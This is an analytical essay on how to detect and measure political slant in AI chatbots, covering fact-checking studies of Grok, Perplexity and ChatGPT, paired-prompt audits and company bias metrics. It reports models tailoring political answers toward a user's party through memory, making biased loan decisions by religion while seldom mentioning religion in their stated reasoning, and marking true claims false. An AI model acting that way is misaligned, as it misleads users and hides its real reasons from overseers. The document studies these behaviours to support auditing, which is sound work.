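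Republicans and Democrats talked to the same model, but Republicans read that its training data leaned left and Democrats read that it leaned right. At most one of these warnings could have described the model's overall slant correctly, yet their effects on the two parties did not differ by a statistically significant amount. People can therefore lose trust after reading about a slant without learning anything about the source's actual slant.

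### Trusting a source less or correcting for its slant

Suppose someone averages her own estimate with an algorithm's, giving the algorithm's a weight *w* between 0 and 1. If the algorithm's figures are *b* points too high on average and her own are right on average, her combined estimates will be *w* × *b* points too high on average. She can reduce this bias by trusting the algorithm less, which lowers *w*, or by subtracting *b* from its figures first.

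The figures from the moving-dots experiment show how much the choice matters. The slanted algorithm overestimated by 25 points on average, and its errors had a standard deviation of about 14 around that average. A typical participant's errors had a standard deviation of about 19. The table gives the weight that makes the combined estimate most accurate if the two sets of errors are independent. Typical error is the square root of the mean squared error.

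| Strategy | Weight on the algorithm | Remaining slant | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the algorithm | 0% | 0 points | 19.0 |
| Choose the best weight | 31% | 7.6 points | 15.8 |
| Subtract 25, then choose the best weight | 65% | 0 points | 11.3 |

Even someone who trusts the slanted algorithm the right amount will still take on nearly a third of its slant. If she knows the direction and size of the slant, she can remove it and trust the algorithm twice as much. People rarely remove the whole slant. In the art-gallery experiment, participants subtracted only about two thirds of the slant from a favourable agency's estimates, even though they had seen the true prices.

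If the algorithm also had extra random error with a standard deviation of 30, the best weight without correction would fall from 31% to 17%, and the remaining slant would fall from 7.6 points to 4.3. Visible errors could therefore limit the harm from a slant, even if they made the slant harder to notice, because people would rely less on the source. But the typical error would rise to 17.3, which is not much better than ignoring the algorithm.

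The same reasoning applies to verdicts that are simply right or wrong. Version two of the fact-checking chatbot errs in A's favour in 12% of its answers and in B's favour in 8%. A wary user who believes a random half of its answers will accept half of its errors and half of its correct answers, but 60% of the errors she accepts will still favour A.

She may also be warier of answers that go against her own views. Suppose she supports A and catches three quarters of the errors that favour B but only a quarter of those that favour A. The errors she misses in A's favour then make up 9% of all answers, and those in B's favour make up 2%. That is a slant of 7 points, compared with 4 if she had believed everything the chatbot told her.

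## Chatbots used as fact-checkers

The fact-checking chatbot in these examples is invented, but real chatbots do the same job. On the social network X, anyone can reply to a post, tag the chatbot Grok and ask whether the post is true. Grok usually answers publicly within about a minute. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) collected 1,671,841 such requests in English, sent from February to September 2025 to either Grok or Perplexity, an AI search engine with its own account on X.

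People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity. Supporters of both parties asked more often about posts by Republicans. Both chatbots were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate.

Renault and colleagues compared the chatbots with human fact-checkers on 100 posts. Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. A revised version of the study used 188 posts. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) reports that in this version Grok-3 agreed with the fact-checkers 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. By these figures, Grok-3 disagrees with a fact-checker about as often as a second fact-checker would.

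Many disagreements are mild. When Grok and Perplexity rated the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time and gave opposite verdicts, one true and one false, only 13.6% of the time. Still, ratings this noisy greatly increase the number of posts an auditor needs. Agreement rates also can't reveal a slant, because they don't show which party the disagreements favour.

### Three explanations for one gap

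The verdicts alone don't show why Republican posts got lower ratings. The chatbots may be slanted against Republicans, the posts may really have been less accurate, or the chatbots and the fact-checkers may share a slant.

Suppose a chatbot checks 100 claims by each of two parties, A and B, and marks 34 of A's claims and 50 of B's as false. The table gives three situations that would produce these verdicts. In the last four rows, "true" and "false" mean true and false according to the yardstick.

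| | Real difference | Slanted chatbot | Slanted chatbot and yardstick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims actually false | A 30, B 50 | A 40, B 40 | A 40, B 40 |
| Claims false by the yardstick | A 30, B 50 | A 40, B 40 | A 30, B 50 |
| A's true claims marked false | 7 of 70 (10%) | 4 of 60 (7%) | 7 of 70 (10%) |
| B's true claims marked false | 5 of 50 (10%) | 12 of 60 (20%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |
| A's false claims marked true | 3 of 30 (10%) | 10 of 40 (25%) | 3 of 30 (10%) |
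| B's false claims marked true | 5 of 50 (10%) | 2 of 40 (5%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |

In the first situation, B's politicians make more false claims, and the chatbot misjudges 10% of both true and false claims from either party. In the second, the parties are equally accurate, but the chatbot rates B's true claims as false more often than A's, and A's false claims as true more often than B's. The chatbot's verdicts are the same in both situations, but an auditor with an unbiased way to check the claims can tell the situations apart by comparing the error rates for each party.

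In the third situation, the chatbot is the same as in the second, but the auditor grades it against fact-checks that share its slant. Everything she can see is the same as in the first situation. To discover that the parties are equally accurate, she would need a second standard that is unlikely to have the same slant.

The table also shows that counting which side each error favours can mislead. In the first situation, 12 errors favour B and 8 favour A, the same 60–40 split as in version two, even though the chatbot treats both parties alike. This happens because A has more true claims that the chatbot can wrongly mark false. The sign test is therefore safe only if the two parties' claims are equally often true in the sample. Otherwise the auditor should compare the parties' error rates separately for true and false claims.

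She needs about 100 graded true claims from each party to tell the second situation's 20% from its 7% with 80% power. The first version of Renault and colleagues' study had human ratings for 100 posts in total.

They note that professional fact-checkers and crowds of ordinary people have also rated Republican posts as less accurate. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) describes Grok as explicitly configured to be "not woke" and to give conservative answers, so a slant against Republicans in Grok alone would be surprising. This evidence suggests that the difference in accuracy is real, at least among the posts that people ask about, but a slant could still make it look larger or smaller than it is.

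### Doubting true claims

A chatbot can also lean towards "false" regardless of who is speaking. An early example comes from *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024), in which ChatGPT checked 40 political headlines, half of them true, with equal numbers favourable to Democrats and Republicans. It identified most of the false headlines, but it called only three of the 20 true ones true and marked the other 17 "false" or "unsure". Participants believed true headlines less after ChatGPT had marked them false.

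This tendency need not favour either party when both have the same number of true headlines, as they did here. But a chatbot that marks a fifth of all true claims false will wrongly reject a larger share of the more accurate party's claims. If 70% of A's claims are true and 50% of B's are, it will wrongly reject 14 of every 100 claims by A and 10 of every 100 by B.

Later models seem to have largely lost this tendency. He et al. built a left-leaning and a right-leaning fact-checking chatbot on GPT-5.1 with web search. The left-leaning one correctly judged 88–91% of true headlines and 90–91% of false ones. The right-leaning one correctly judged 80–86% of true headlines and 85–91% of false ones, so it may still have been slightly too ready to doubt.

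Wack and Warren's check of 600 requests allows a rough estimate of Grok's error rates. Where Perplexity's model could decide, it agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones, and it rated 60% of the posts with mixed verdicts as accurate. Weighted by how often Grok gives each verdict, these figures suggest that Grok marks about 14% of accurate posts false and about 14% of inaccurate posts true. Both rates could be too low, since chatbots that search the same web may share mistakes.

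Archives of published fact-checks are a poor place to look for this kind of slant because they contain few true claims. Fact-checkers choose which claims to check and tend to choose false ones. Wack and Warren calculated that only 8% of verdicts from 39 fact-checking organisations were "true". Grok answers whatever users ask, and when it gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4% of the posts true.

The shortage of true claims matters when researchers use an archive to test a model. *Request a Note* (2025) compared a GPT model's verdicts with those of PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation. The model was right about 82% of the 49 true claims and 80% of the 1,016 false ones. With so few true claims, the 95% interval for the first figure runs from about 69% to 90%, so the similar percentages are weak evidence that the model is balanced. A program that called every claim false would have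 been right 95% of the time, compared with 80% overall for the model.

Some tests contain only false claims, so a chatbot that denied everything would get a perfect score. For its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), the ratings company NewsGuard tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims that were spreading online. The chatbots repeated the claims more than 28% of the time.

### Grading a chatbot against what it has read

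In the largest of these tests of political fact-checking, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues gave 15 models more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had checked over 18 years (*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, 2025). Each model had to choose one of PolitiFact's six labels, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", or answer that it lacked enough information.

The models were scored by macro F1, the average of their F1 scores on the six labels. A label's F1 combines the share of the model's uses of that label that were correct with the share of claims deserving the label that received it. Random guessing would score about 0.17 at most. Standard models working from memory scored between 0.1 and 0.3. Reasoning models scored only 0.06 higher on average, according to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence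 Can Help*, and web search helped OpenAI's models moderately. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models perform.

The best score, 0.90, came from a model that the researchers had given summaries of PolitiFact's articles. Each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, so a model that found the right summary could copy the answer. This shows that models can use a good archive if given one. It also matches the case in the third column of the table, because any slant in PolitiFact's verdicts would pass into the model's answers and be counted as accuracy.

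Chatbots in ordinary use can also draw on the fact-checks they are graded against. The models with web search cited PolitiFact more than any other source. Full Fact (2026) found that several chatbots corrected their mistakes after it published a fact-check, sometimes citing the article. Grading those chatbots against Full Fact's verdicts would then partly compare Full Fact with itself.

The cited sources also leaned left, even with PolitiFact excluded. DeVerna and colleagues measured this by whether Democrats or Republicans had shared more links to each site on Twitter, which describes the site's audience. NewsGuard rated nearly 99% of the sources as generally credible. The political lean of the sites a chatbot cites doesn't establish whether its verdicts are slanted.

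Macro F1 can't show whether a model favors one party, because it ignores the direction of an error. If PolitiFact rated a claim "Mostly false", a model's score drops as much for answering "False" as for answering "Half true". An auditor could measure the direction by numbering the labels from 1 to 6 and subtracting PolitiFact's number from the model's. Averaging the differences by party, among claims with the same PolitiFact label, would show whether the model rates one party's claims more favorably than PolitiFact does.

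### Fact-checkers with a deliberate slant

He and colleagues deliberately slanted their two chatbots. Each searched only news sites of its own political side, had instructions to reflect that side's outlook, and cited fact-checking organisations where possible. The headlines were well suited to measuring slant because 33 true and 33 false ones were favourable to Democrats, and the same numbers were favourable to Republicans.

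The 705 American participants rated their trust in eight headlines from 1 to 5, discussed each headline with a chatbot, and then rated their trust again. In the first study, 412 people used both chatbots, and in the second, 293 people chose one of them. Average trust changed as follows.

| Headline and verdict | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| True, marked true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True, marked false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
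| False, marked false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False, marked true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

When a chatbot rejected a true headline, trust fell by about as much as it rose after a correct verdict. Participants resisted more when a chatbot endorsed a false headline, so rejecting a true one moved trust two to four times as far. Even a chatbot that makes both errors equally often could therefore leave its users too doubtful.

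Most participants recognised which way each chatbot leaned, which was easy because they had seen a list of its typical news sources and each citation had a blue or red badge. But this made little difference to how far they followed the verdicts. In the first study, a correct "true" verdict raised trust less when both the chatbot and the headline were far from the participant's politics. There was no such pattern for false headlines.

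Participants had good reason to follow a slanted fact-checker here, since both chatbots were right about at least 80% of headlines. The weak effect of politics still contrasts with DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, where a warning about ChatGPT's party lean cut its persuasive effect by about a quarter. The difference may be because those warnings told people the source was slanted against their side, while He and colleagues' participants had to judge the lean for themselves.

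Renault and colleagues found a similar contrast in an experiment on the beliefs of 1,592 Americans. Fact-checks by chatbots made participants' beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. Republicans and Democrats responded differently to fact-checks they knew came from Grok, but not to those they knew came from Perplexity. People may therefore discount a chatbot because of its political reputation, whatever the direction of its actual errors.

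In He and colleagues' second study, 89% of liberals chose the left-leaning chatbot and 64% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. People who choose a chatbot that shares their leaning will probably find its slant harder to notice, because its errors will tend to support what they already believe.

Slant can also hide in answers that are neither right nor wrong. In the first study, an "unverifiable" verdict on a true headline lowered trust by 0.63 points, but in the second study trust rose by 0.19 after the same verdict. A chatbot could damage one party by calling its true claims unverifiable more often than the other's, and an auditor who counted only wrong verdicts would miss this slant.

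### Errors in everyday use

In February 2026, Full Fact began asking several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT about claims it was about to debunk. It found 39 major errors in five months. Google objected that the models were out of date, and OpenAI said the test did not use the ordinary version of ChatGPT.

Full Fact listed the errors but did not record which political side each one favoured. In one, Grok accepted an AI-generated image of a rally against the party Reform UK as real, which might help Reform's opponents. In another, Grok and a Gemini model accepted AI-generated videos of crowds of Muslims praying in London streets, which might help campaigners against immigration.

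A tally of such cases would partly reflect which fakes were in circulation. If most fakes favour one side, a chatbot that labels every fake as genuine will make most of its errors in that side's favour, even though it treats both sides the same. An auditor needs fakes of similar quality from both sides, and some genuine images, to test whether a chatbot treats the sides differently.

The election study that McQue reported for NPR is much larger. Its sponsor's summary, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026), covers 151,872 answers from seven AI services about candidates and voting in 63 close races. About 5.1% of answers contained a clear factual error, and 10.9% contained either a clear error or a misleading claim. In the summary, the sponsor compares services, question types and languages, but doesn't say which party the errors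 favoured.

The researchers asked about the main attacks on Democratic candidates in ten races but asked no matching questions about Republicans, which would have made it difficult to compare the parties. They did use matching questions to compare languages. When questions about voting were asked in Spanish, 32% of the responses were a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

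NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) used 30 questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Like NewsGuard's monitor, the test can show how often chatbots accept propaganda, but not how often they wrongly dismiss true reports from the same countries.

Forum AI gave a breakdown by political direction only for biased answers. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that those from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left, while Grok's mostly leaned right. Almost 36% of all answers about elections contained a factual error, as did nearly 52% of Grok's. The direction of the biased answers doesn't show which side the errors favoured, because an error could favour the left in an answer whose tone favoured the right.

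*Artificial Ignorance* (Issues & Insights, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Just Facts counted chatbots' falsehoods by political side. The group gave four chatbots 100 multiple-choice questions designed to elicit falsehoods popular on the left or on the right. One question was what share of American households with children have a child who goes hungry because of poverty on an average day.

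An audit should count both left-wing and right-wing falsehoods, but the result depends heavily on who writes the questions. If the questions about left-wing falsehoods are harder, an unslanted chatbot will get more of them wrong and seem to lean left. People from both sides would have to agree on the questions and the correct answers, and the auditor would have to show that the two sets of questions are equally difficult.

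### What users notice

Many people want chatbots to check facts for them. Anchor Change's *Voters Are Using AI to Fact Check* describes a poll of American voters who had used AI for political information or might do so. Of these voters, 43% named fact-checking as one of the uses, and 44% named summaries of news or political topics.

About half of the Americans who get news from chatbots say they have seen information there that they thought was inaccurate. That figure does not measure how many errors people catch, because some of the information may have been correct and people who noticed nothing may have missed errors.

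Wack and Warren asked 1,000 American adults how often Grok judges claims to be true. The median answer was 45–54%, which includes the actual figure of 51.4%. That range was also the middle option, a natural choice for anyone guessing, so the match may not mean that people have a good sense of Grok's verdicts overall. Even someone who knew the overall rate couldn't tell from it whether Grok favors one party.

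Much less is known about what people do after they notice an error. They might check another source, trust the chatbot less or stop using it. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) examined 169,137 exchanges with Grok from its first months on X, of which 17.8% were requests to verify something. It found that 76.8% of users had called on Grok only once. The true share is probably lower, because the study used only a sample of Grok's replies and would have missed many repeat requests. The data also don't show whether these users left because of an error or had nothing more to ask.

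One user is unlikely to see enough answers to learn which way Grok's errors lean, but Grok's replies on X are public, so a researcher can collect thousands of its replies to different users. In two months of early 2026, Wack and Warren obtained 23,572 clear verdicts from a 10% sample of requests. If they also had fair and accurate ratings of the same posts and knew which party each post favoured, they could fill in the table above for Grok and detect a slant of one percentage point.

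## Measuring political slant in chatbots whose answers vary

Unlike factual questions, political questions such as whether the United States should keep the death penalty have no correct answer that an auditor can look up. The auditor instead has to judge which side a chatbot's answer favours, and the answers change from one run to the next. Some political slants are large enough to show up in thirty answers, while others appear only in an audit designed to find them.

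### Slants that thirty answers reveal

In June 2026, the Washington Post put political questions to six chatbots and noted whether each answer gave left-leaning arguments, right-leaning ones or both. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one answer. The published percentages all fit a test of 30 questions, which would mean 24 left-leaning answers and one right-leaning one. If you tossed a fair coin 25 times, you would get a split at least that lopsided about once in 645,000 attempts.

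Claude Opus 4.8 gave 13 purely left-leaning answers and no purely right-leaning ones. On the same assumption, this is as likely as a coin landing the same way 13 times in a row, which happens on average once in 4,096 attempts. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave two purely left-leaning answers and no purely right-leaning ones, which is no evidence of a slant because a coin lands the same way twice in half of all attempts. The share of purely left-leaning answers was 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 40% for Grok 4.3 and 50% for Arya, a chatbot that the social network Gab markets as conservative.

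Ordinary readers see the slant too. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study in which Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies. More than 10,000 Americans then rated which way the answers leaned. On 18 of the questions, the raters judged nearly all the models' answers to be left-leaning. Republicans saw a left slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven.

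Participants rated OpenAI's models as four times as slanted as Google's, and their average ratings for Google and DeepSeek were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. If people mistook all variation for slant, they would have rated every company as equally slanted. But the researchers asked about slant directly and averaged many ratings. Someone reading a single answer for another purpose might not notice any slant.

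The pattern also appears outside the United States. Stephanie Brandl and her colleagues gave popular models a questionnaire from the 2022 Danish general election, and the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reports that all the models tended to favour certain parties when asked for voting advice.

### Telling a small slant from run-to-run variation

Suppose an auditor suspects that a chatbot adapts its political answers to the person asking. She asks the same question from a Democrat's account and from a Republican's, and the answers differ. That proves little, because two answers to the same person would also differ, just as two rolls of the same die are 1.9 apart on average.

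She therefore needs a baseline, which she gets by asking the question twice under identical conditions and measuring the gap between the two answers. She then subtracts that baseline from the gap between answers given under different conditions. If the conditions make no difference, the result should be close to zero.

She also has to record the direction of each difference, because its size alone doesn't show which side gained. She can then use the repeated answers to estimate how far chance alone could move the average difference from zero.

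Paired prompts also help because they remove the variation between topics such as tariffs and abortion. Raters should not know which condition produced an answer, since a rater who expects it to favour Republicans may well rate it that way.

### Princeton's audit of ChatGPT's memory

*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), by Princeton University's Algorithms+Elections Project, combined these methods in the last days before the November 2026 midterm elections. It tested whether ChatGPT's memory, which draws on a user's earlier conversations, changes its political answers. The researchers recruited 160 users in five states with competitive Senate races. These users installed a browser extension that used their own accounts to ask ChatGPT about candidates' positions, the current administration, local election news and whom to vote for.

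The extension sent each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated the answers from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). Each judge received all four answers together in random order and was not told which ones had used memory.

The difference between answers with memory on and answers with memory off was 0.12 standard deviations larger than the difference between two answers with the same setting, or roughly 0.1 points on the judges' scale. On average, memory moved answers towards the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations, or about 0.08 points. The average would be the same if one answer in twelve moved a full point towards that party and the rest didn't change.

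Some answers moved much further. When a Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy asked whom to vote for in Michigan, one answer with memory off scored 0, while one with memory on scored −3 and recommended the Democratic candidate. When a Republican asked about Ohio, one answer with memory off scored −1.5 and one with memory on scored 0. The personalised answer to the Republican was the neutral one, but it still counts as a move towards the user's side. The audit measures movement, so it does not require deciding where neutral lies.

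ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers to questions about whom to vote for. Both answers came with memory on, which would happen by chance one time in four. An auditor who looked only for endorsements would have found almost no sign of a slant. The project also found no substantial differences in sources or tone, and it suggests that the slant comes from what the answers emphasise.

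By the two-group formula, detecting a shift of 0.10 standard deviations takes 15.7 × 100, or about 1,570 answers with memory on and as many with it off. The project could use fewer answers because it compared answers to the same question in the same account. If the question and the account explain half of the variance, about 390 sets of four answers are enough, which is two or three questions from each participant. This estimate assumes that memory affects everyone equally. It probably doesn't, so more sets are probably needed.

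The results are preliminary, and the project reports that the shift towards the user's party is significant only at the 5% level. The judges may also have been able to guess which answers used memory, because an answer that mentions a user's job or worries is probably personalised. Such details may also hint at the user's party.

### Why no single user could see the shift

A user who leaves memory on never sees the answers she would have received without it. To measure the average shift using her own account, she would need about 1,570 rated answers with memory on and 1,570 with it off. According to Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), about 5.75% of US conversations with Claude touch on politics, public policy or social issues. At that rate, a person who has ten conversations a day would need seven and a half years to collect 1,570 political ones with memory on, and another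 seven and a half with it off.

She would do better to compare answers with a supporter of the other party. The answers they get move in opposite directions, so the gap between them is 0.20 standard deviations, and they need only about 390 answers each to detect it. On her own, she is also unlikely to become suspicious, because an answer that leans slightly towards her side will probably seem fair to her.

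Many professional auditors would also miss the shift, because they typically send questions through a programming interface, where the model has no earlier conversations to draw on. Even an auditor who collected answers from real accounts would miss it if she averaged over equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, because the two shifts would cancel out.

### Small slants in paired applications

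Paired prompts can also reveal small slants in decisions. *Biases in the Blind Spot*, the source of the 52 biases averaging 3.4 percentage points, tested seven models on job applications, loans and university admissions. A language model suggested attributes that might affect the decision, such as religion or a formal tone, and wrote two versions of each application that were meant to differ only in that attribute. Each test had between 766 and 2,500 applications available.

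In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often for applicants with a minority religion. The reported *p*-value implies that its decision changed in about 350 of the 2,500 pairs, favouring the minority applicant roughly 220 times and the other applicant about 130 times. This 63 to 37 split is close to the 60 to 40 split in version two of the fact-checking chatbot. A loan officer who looked at a handful of pairs would have found decisions favouring each side.

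The paired decisions can be scored like the fact-checker's errors, as +1, −1 or 0, so the same formulas apply. If 14% of decisions change, as they did here, an auditor needs about 800 pairs to detect a 3.7-point slant with 80% power. If she used two separate groups of applications instead, with an approval rate near 50%, she would need about 2,900 applications in each group.

At the same rate of changed decisions, the smallest detectable effect is 2.1 points with 2,500 pairs and 3.8 with 766. The researchers also used a stricter threshold to account for testing many attributes, which raises these figures to 2.9 and 5.2 points when there are twenty attributes. Smaller slants can still be detected in models that change their decisions less often, which may explain why the list includes one of 1.5 points.

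The paper describes its effect sizes as lower bounds because its strict tests reject borderline cases. Such tests do miss real biases, but they also tend to select biases that chance has exaggerated. Some of the 52 biases may therefore be smaller than they look, and the reported 95% interval includes zero for about a third of the 52.

However, chance doesn't explain the overall pattern well. All 22 of the gender biases favoured women, and all 21 of the racial or ethnic ones favoured minority groups, whereas false alarms would go in both directions. Some of these are variants of the same test, so they are not 43 independent findings. The researchers also gave one model 40 secret biases through its instructions. Their procedure found 34 of them and got the direction of all 34 right.

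Reading the models' written reasoning would not have revealed these slants. In the loan test, Claude Sonnet 4 mentioned religion in only 12.4% of the responses where its decision changed. For one pair of applications with identical finances, it treated the applicant's debts as insurmountable in one version and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other. Someone reviewing the decisions one at a time would find a plausible reason for each rejection.

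The list leaves out slants that the models acknowledged in more than 30% of the changed decisions. Grok 4.1 Fast has no entries for university admissions, largely because it discussed applicants' demographics openly. It still had biases that the list omits, so a reader who treated the list as a ranking of fairness would think Grok was fairer than it was.

### What the companies count as bias

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish measures of political bias in their own models. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) counts five things as bias:

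- dismissing the user's political viewpoint
- amplifying the political stance in the user's question
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side selectively when several views are legitimate
- refusing political questions without a valid reason

OpenAI wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, each worded from five political angles, and used the GPT-5 thinking model to score the answers for bias from 0 to 1. The older models scored as high as 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity scored above zero.

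OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most ChatGPT responses have nothing to do with politics. If 5.75% were political, as with conversations on Claude, 0.01% of all responses would equal about 0.17% of the political ones. That is still very few, but the estimate counts only individual responses in which a grader can recognise bias. A shift of 0.08 points, like the one Princeton found, could be present across thousands of answers without making any one of them look biased.

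Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses pairs of prompts written from opposing political positions, such as requests for an essay supporting each party's healthcare policy. A model is even-handed if it answers both requests with similar depth, engagement and evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would receive a low score. Anthropic separately measures how often models acknowledge opposing views and how often they refuse.

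On 1,350 pairs, the even-handedness scores were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. Newer models have replaced most of these. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes that model as slightly more even-handed on political prompts than Opus 5.

Neither company's overall score shows which side a model favours, and many fact-checking audits have the same weakness. Anthropic could count how many failures favour each side, but a model that scores 95% fails only about 67 of the 1,350 pairs. That is enough to reliably detect a split of 67% to 33%. Detecting a split of 60% to 40% takes about 194 failures, and therefore nearly 3,900 pairs.

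Anthropic warns that results may vary between runs somewhat more than its confidence intervals indicate, because each run generates new answers. Running the whole test twice on the same model would, like Princeton's repeated questions, show how much the results vary.

Hall (2025), in *AI's Political Architecture*, objects that both companies let their own models decide what counts as biased. A model may miss a slant it shares, and he reports that AI ratings of slant often differ from the public's. But Anthropic repeated part of its test with OpenAI's GPT-5 as the grader. The two graders agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise.

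The graders may agree because they share errors, as with the nine AI judges described earlier, but their disagreements are informative. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs that Claude failed because one answer only acknowledged that the issue was complex, without doing what the user had asked. This difference affected Llama 4's score the most, so the model's apparent even-handedness depends partly on whether such pairs count as equal treatment.

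### Where neutral lies

Many auditors use political questionnaires, and *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) notes that these consistently find a left lean in language models. But a score may partly reflect how the auditor worded the questions. In *PoliticsBench*, Khetan and Khetan (2026) put eight models through 20 role-play scenarios, such as a dispute over a union at work, and then reworded the scenarios without changing their substance. Scores for particular political values varied more between wordings in the later stages of a scenario. In the hiring test described above, Claude Sonnet 4's preference for women ranged from 2.8 to 5.1 points depending on how the application signalled gender.

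Some of that range is due to chance. An auditor can average out much of the rest by writing many versions of each question, unless the versions are all slanted in the same direction.

Random error also affected which models Khetan and Khetan found to be slanted. Their scale runs from −100 (right) to +100 (left). Seven models averaged between 25 and 39, and all were significantly left-leaning. Grok averaged −7.8, but its scores varied so much between scenarios (a standard deviation of 30.8, compared with 8.1 for GPT) that this average was not significantly different from zero (*p* = 0.27). With 20 scenarios, the test could reliably detect a lean in a model as variable as Grok only if the lean was at least about 20 points. It would almost certainly have detected a 7.8-point lean to the right in GPT.

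Whether Grok appears slanted also depends on which score counts as neutral. Khetan and Khetan had their three AI judges score three control answers, one clearly left-leaning, one clearly right-leaning and one balanced. The judges gave the balanced answer similar scores, averaging +15.5. If that is the true neutral point, Grok's average is 23 points to the right of it, which is more than three standard errors. The other seven models would still be significantly left of neutral, but by 40% to 63% less than if neutral were zero.

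*Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found a similar tendency when models classified news articles. The models often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning. They correctly identified 19.2% of "Far Left" content but only 2.0% of "Far Right" content. AI judges with this tendency would exaggerate a left slant in the chatbots they grade. But they can't fully explain the left slant, because Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's human raters, including many Democrats, saw it too.

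A judge who places every answer 15 points too far left has little effect on the result in Princeton's design. The error is the same with memory on and memory off, so it cancels when the auditor subtracts one score from the other.

Grok's results show how much the choice of test matters. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) had models answer survey questions as if they were American voters, and compared their answers with those of real respondents. The table lists its Grok result alongside those of the other tests, which used different versions of Grok.

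| What the test measured | Result for Grok |
|---|---|
| Answers to a voter survey | Most conservative models on average |
| Americans' ratings, first study | Second most left-leaning of eight companies |
| Americans' ratings, late summer 2025 | Most left-leaning major model |
| Even-handedness on paired prompts | 96% |
| Values shown in role-play | Slightly right-leaning, not significant |
| Arguments in answers, June 2026 | Only left-leaning in 40% of answers |

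Differences between versions may explain some of this, but the tests also measure different things. A model can write equally good essays for both parties when asked and still favour one side when a user asks for its own view. Anthropic's even-handedness score mainly measures whether the essays are equally good, while the Washington Post's test mainly measures whether the model's stated views favour one side.

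The tests also compare models against different standards. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* placed every model on the Democratic side of American voters, but the models looked more moderate when compared with legislators and judges. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro argued against the death penalty, which most Americans support. That is a slant if the average voter is the standard, but someone who thinks the evidence or the moral arguments favour abolition would not call it one.

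Another possible standard is to give both sides equal space. Gemini 3.1 Pro came close, presenting both sides in 93% of its answers. It was also the only model to offer an argument for using the US military to conquer new territory. Scoring balance alone would give full marks to an answer Hall recalls from February 2024, when an earlier Gemini would not say whether Hitler or Elon Musk's memes had done more harm to society.

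These disagreements matter most for models near the middle, such as Grok. GPT-5.5 gave 24 purely left-leaning answers and one purely right-leaning answer, a split too lopsided for run-to-run variation to explain, and moving the neutral point a little would not balance it. An auditor would still find a slant even if she dropped ten of the 24 because the evidence on those questions clearly supports the left-leaning answer. The remaining split would be 14 to one, and 15 flips of a fair coin produce a split that lopsided only about once in 1,000 attempts.

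## What readers make of errors in the news

News readers had decades of practice at finding errors before chatbots existed. In August 2025, 42% of US adults said they often came across news they thought was inaccurate, and 10% said they rarely or never did, according to Pew Research Center's *Many Americans say they often come across inaccurate news*. A slanted outlet could pass off its errors as ordinary mistakes if readers put errors down to carelessness. Readers who put them down to slant might catch that outlet, but they would also accuse outlets that had made honest mistakes.

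### Carelessness or intent

*Americans See Skepticism of News Media as Healthy* (Gottfried, Walker and Mitchell, 2020) reports a Pew survey of 10,300 US adults from February and March 2020. Respondents rated five possible reasons for significant mistakes in news stories.

| Reason for mistakes | Major | Minor | Not a reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless reporting | 55% | 34% | 10% |
| News breaking too quickly | 53% | 32% | 15% |
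| Wrong information from a source | 51% | 39% | 9% |
| Desire to mislead | 44% | 35% | 20% |
| Lack of expertise | 44% | 40% | 16% |

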